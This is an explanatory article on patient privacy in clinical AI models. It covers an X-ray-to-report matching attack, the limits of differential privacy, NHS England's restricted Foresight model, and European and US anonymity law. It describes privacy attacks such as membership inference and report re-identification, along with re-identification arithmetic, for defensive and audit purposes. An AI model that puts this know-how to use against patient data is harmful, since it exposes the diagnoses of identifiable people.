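Both kinds of fine-tuning made the attack more successful. Private fine-tuning increased its success less than non-private fine-tuning did, but that isn't good evidence that noise helps, because the researchers kept the private version that matched the fewest validation images and the non-private version that matched the most.

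Differential privacy limits how much any one training image can change the model. The attack works because the model has learned in general how a radiologist describes an enlarged heart or a pacemaker, and removing any single training image would leave that skill almost unchanged. The matches would therefore still succeed with the guarantee in force, whether at ε = 1.99 or at a far smaller budget. The attack doesn't test whether an image was in the training data, and the X-rays it matched came from patients whom the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning. In the results for CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K, private training on patients in Boston made it easier to match the X-rays of people treated elsewhere.

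Memorisation may still contribute, because the pretraining sources for both MedSigLIP and BioViL-T include MIMIC-CXR, and so perhaps some of the test patients. The experiment can't separate memorisation from general skill.

Damaging the model does not solve the problem either. Scrambling BioViL-T's image and text outputs cut correct matches to 8% or less, but it also left the model unable to connect findings to images, with an AUC of 0.48 on that task. An attacker could also use another public model. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained new final layers on public pairs of images and reports, matches on MIMIC-CXR rose to 82%.

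The hospital's choice of what to publish matters more. Paraphrasing the reports barely affected the attack. Reducing each one to a list of 14 findings cut the share of correct matches among the 1,000 most confident from 29% to 2%, but also removed details such as which lung is affected and how large a nodule is. Publishing fewer attributes loses less information. A hospital that knows the true pairs can run the attack on its own data before a release, without any training, to see how much each attribute helps the attack. In ReXGradient-160K, the year of the scan alone reduced the typical number of candidate reports from 327 to 24.

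## England's Foresight model: restricted access and legal anonymity

NHS England, which runs England's public health service, has not published Foresight, its generative model of patient histories. It keeps the records and the trained model inside its own computer system and admits only approved researchers. Restricting access adds no noise, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. This makes it the main alternative to differential privacy for a model that its owner doesn't need to release.

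### A model of a whole country

Like the hospital models described earlier, Foresight predicts the next events in a patient's timeline. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on coded events such as diagnoses, admissions, medications and vaccinations. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 events per person. An earlier version used data from only two NHS hospital groups, according to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). The researchers wanted data on the whole population because smaller datasets often miss rare diseases and minority groups.

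The work took place in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, which holds the data and runs researchers' programs on it. NHS England told Digital Health News that researchers can take results out only after NHS staff have checked that the results could not identify a patient (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The trained model also stays inside. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, but NHS England says neither can see the data, the model or its outputs.

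NHS England's published safeguards are de-identification, access limited to approved researchers, oversight of anything exported, and public involvement. The list does not include differential privacy or privacy audits, but it is brief, so the researchers may have used either or both.

### Why NHS England paused it

King's College London announced the Foresight project on 7 May 2025. By early June, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had objected. The committee had not known that an AI model was being trained on patient data that family doctors (GPs) had supplied for Covid-19 research. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data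 concerns*. The college's chair wanted to be sure that "data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Although nobody reported a leak, NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement behind the project. In a complaint to the ICO, the campaign group medConfidential (2025) dated those reviews to June 2020 and July 2021. The agreement covered a broad programme on Covid and heart disease, and Foresight began under it only in 2023. The campaign group found no sign in the published minutes that the advisers had considered Foresight itself. It is a harsh critic of the project, but it took both dates from NHS England's own minutes. Because the advisers reviewed the agreement before Foresight began, each side could believe it was right.

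Differential privacy would not have settled this dispute, because even a model trained at ε = 0.1 would have used the GP data for the purpose the doctors questioned.

NHS England's page, last edited on 14 July 2025, describes the project as paused. More than a year later, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reported that it still was. That post quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun to measure its accuracy, but had not yet asked to export even summary results. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), nobody has submitted the project for approval.

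In February 2026 the government let NHS England reuse the Covid-era GP data. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) limits this to people taking part in approved studies. Foresight's developers did not ask the 57 million patients whose data it uses for consent, so the new rule does not appear to cover it.

The ICO's view is only partly public. According to medConfidential, the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it.

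### Which attackers restricted access removes

| Who | What they can reach while the model stays inside | What differential privacy would add |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone releases the model |
| An approved researcher | The records and the model | Nothing, since the records reveal more than the model |
| A thief who copies the records | The records | Nothing |
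| A thief who copies only the model | The weights | A limit on what they reveal about any one patient |
| A doctor allowed to query the model but not the records, if the NHS ever uses it in care | The model's predictions | The same limit |

Restricting access to a model keeps out almost everyone who could attack it if it were published, including people who would use methods not yet invented. As long as the restrictions work, they protect against outsiders better than any privacy budget.

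Only de-identification protects patients from an approved researcher who knows them. medConfidential explains that NHS England replaces names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but leaves the dates of other events unchanged, so a woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly unique in the data. As a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 women had three births in the five years covered. With at least 300 days between births, there are about 350 million possible sets of three dates, so if births were spread evenly, the chance that another woman shares all of hers would be about one in 3,500. A researcher who knows when a friend's children were born could find her record and read the rest of it, and only supervision and penalties can deter this.

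People with permission can also leak data by accident, without breaking any access rule. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that buys a note-writing assistant whose training data included discharge summaries with names in them. A doctor accepts a suggested sentence that puts another patient's name and appointment in the chart.

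The rules can also fail. According to medConfidential, users could download all the data from the "safe" analysis platform of UK Biobank, which stores health data from volunteers, and copies appeared online. The NHS platform is a separate system, so this does not show that it has the same flaw, but it does show that keeping data inside a platform depends on the software and the people enforcing the rules.

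NHS staff check results before they leave the platform, which works better for tables than for models. By the √(d/n) formula from the first section, a million published averages over all 57 million people separate members from non-members by only 0.13 standard deviations. For averages over 200 patients with a rare disease, 200 numbers are enough to separate them by one standard deviation, and identifying someone as a member reveals their diagnosis. A checker can count the patients behind each number in a table and block the risky ones, but nobody can inspect several gigabytes of model weights this way. medConfidential therefore argues that researchers should test such models inside the platform and take out only the medical findings.

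### A wall that lasts only while the model stays put

Restricted access can't protect a model meant for publication, because anyone who downloads the weights can attack them indefinitely on their own computer. Pressure to widen access can also grow after training. NHS England lists testing the approach in other nations among the project's aims, which would mean either moving the weights or training a new model there. The project's entry in a register run by HDR UK, the charity that arranged the researchers' access, mentions securely sharing the work with approved researchers, the NHS and the government. If the researchers trained Foresight without noise, they would have to retrain it to give it a differential privacy guarantee.

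A developer can combine restricted access with differential privacy, and national datasets suit this best because they are so large. Training on 57 million patients instead of 100,000 allows batches 570 times larger at the same sampling rate. If the number of updates and the noise level σ also stay the same, the privacy guarantee is unchanged, but the noise in the average gradient is 570 times smaller. If each patient's whole timeline forms one training sequence, the usual per-sequence guarantee covers the patient.

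Training with differential privacy in larger batches would need far more computing, and performance would still fall most on the rare diseases that justified using national data. A disease with 60 patients in England would contribute only 60 clipped gradients per pass through the data, however many people without the disease were included. Restricting access to the model instead lets it learn from those 60 patients' records without clipping or added noise.

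The restricted access also prevents independent audits. Nobody outside the platform can measure how much Foresight memorised or check how well it predicts until NHS England grants them access or releases results.

### When nearly everyone is in the data

Membership attacks matter little here because almost everybody in England is in the training data. An attacker who detects a neighbour's record learns only what was already almost certain. A missing record may reveal slightly more because, according to medConfidential, the GP data exclude people who opted out through their doctor. Membership would reveal a cancer diagnosis if a hospital fine-tuned the model only on its cancer patients.

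An attacker would more likely know part of a person's history and want to learn another attribute, such as an abortion or a psychiatric diagnosis. Data on the whole population makes this easier because it removes the deniability that Jebreel and colleagues describe. If only one record matches what the attacker knows, it must be that person's, as long as the details are correct and the person did not opt out.

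This would work through the model instead of the records only if Foresight had memorised the person's diagnosis rather than inferred it from other events. Foresight's researchers had a test set. If it consists of people left out of training, they could check for memorisation inside the platform with the comparison that Stibbe and colleagues made, which showed only slight memorisation in a model trained on 228,508 patients. Foresight was trained on about 250 times as many patients, which should make each one harder to memorise, but it may also be a much larger model, which could memorise more, so its memorisation needs to be measured directly.

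### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. It protects health data more strictly and does not cover anonymous data. If a model's weights count as personal data, their holder needs a legal basis for keeping them and may have to respond to patients' erasure requests. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that removing a patient's influence from trained weights is difficult.

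The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use:

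- someone extracting personal data about the training patients directly from the model, including with some probability short of certainty;
- someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators judge each model separately. They can consider how the developer selected and prepared the data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The Board names differential privacy as one example of a suitable training technique, but does not require it or set a value for ε.

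The Board also accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only employees can use. The same weights could therefore be anonymous inside a platform like NHS England's and become personal data once released. While access stays restricted, a hospital has a legal argument for anonymity as well as a practical protection.

The Board's test concerns people whose data went into training, so a model that passes can still produce personal data about others. If an employer uses a dosing model to guess a named worker's gene variant, the guess is that worker's personal data, and the employer has to justify it under the GDPR.

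Since the Opinion, European law has moved towards making the status of data depend on who holds them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree. Under such a rule, a model's weights might be personal data for the hospital that trained the model but not for a company that received the weights.

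A separate law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, will make secure platforms the normal way to access health records for research in the EU. Most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Researchers will be able to download only non-personal data from these platforms, so whether they can take a trained model out may depend on whether it legally counts as personal data.

England is outside the EU, so the Board's opinions do not bind its regulator, but UK law defines personal data in nearly the same way. When the researchers announced the project in May 2025, the science minister called the NHS data "anonymised", and the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* quotes its chief medical officer calling the data "anonymous". Both descriptions are hard to defend because, as medConfidential pointed out,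 pseudonymised data are still personal data under ICO guidance.

A later judgment strengthens that position. After attackers took payment card data from the retailer DSG, the company argued that it had no duty to secure the data because the attackers could not identify the cardholders. The Court of Appeal held that the duty depends on whether the company itself could identify them, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's newsletter *Data Matters April 2026* (2026). By the same reasoning, NHS England must protect the records even from people who could not identify anyone in them, if NHS England itself could. Neither the guidance nor the judgment settles whether Foresight's weights are personal data.

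### The two American routes

In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) cover identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. The rules do not cover data that meet their standard for de-identification. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the two ways to meet that standard.

Under Safe Harbor, the more common route, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographic detail below the state level, and all parts of dates except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. It would have to remove the exact dates of birth that single out a mother of three in the English data, but it could keep the patterns of blood results and X-ray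 pixels that a membership attacker uses.

Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. The expert could use differential privacy's proven limit on an attacker's success as part of the argument. The US health department's guidance says that no single numerical level of risk counts as "very small" in every case, and it does not specify a value of ε.

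Both routes were written for datasets, and nobody has settled how they apply to a model. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that if an audit shows that a hospital's model, trained on Safe Harbor data, reproduces recognisable patient histories, this could call into question whether the hospital still lacks actual knowledge of a risk. That gives a cautious hospital an incentive not to run the audit.

### No legal value of ε

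None of these rules requires differential privacy or treats a particular ε as sufficient. The EU's AI Act imposes risk-management duties on many clinical systems but, as Tonekaboni and colleagues note, sets no threshold for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference. The NIST guidelines described earlier are advisory.

It would be hard to choose a number. European regulators ask whether an attack is unlikely enough, and Kulynych and colleagues' method can express a guarantee in those terms, such as a rise from 0.01% to at most 0.33% in an attacker's chance of guessing a record. A regulator could call that risk insignificant because it is small, or object that it is up to 33 times the original chance. The answer may differ between a general hospital's X-rays and an HIV clinic's blood tests. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue for matching the safeguards to the setting instead of fixing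 technical requirements in law.

Without a regulatory threshold for ε, a hospital that trains with strict noise loses accuracy and gains no legal certainty, while one that removes 18 identifiers and trains without noise can cite a clear rule. Regulators could narrow this gap by asking anyone who releases a clinical model to state the unit of privacy, the full guarantee and the results of an audit. They would not need to set one ε for all of medicine.
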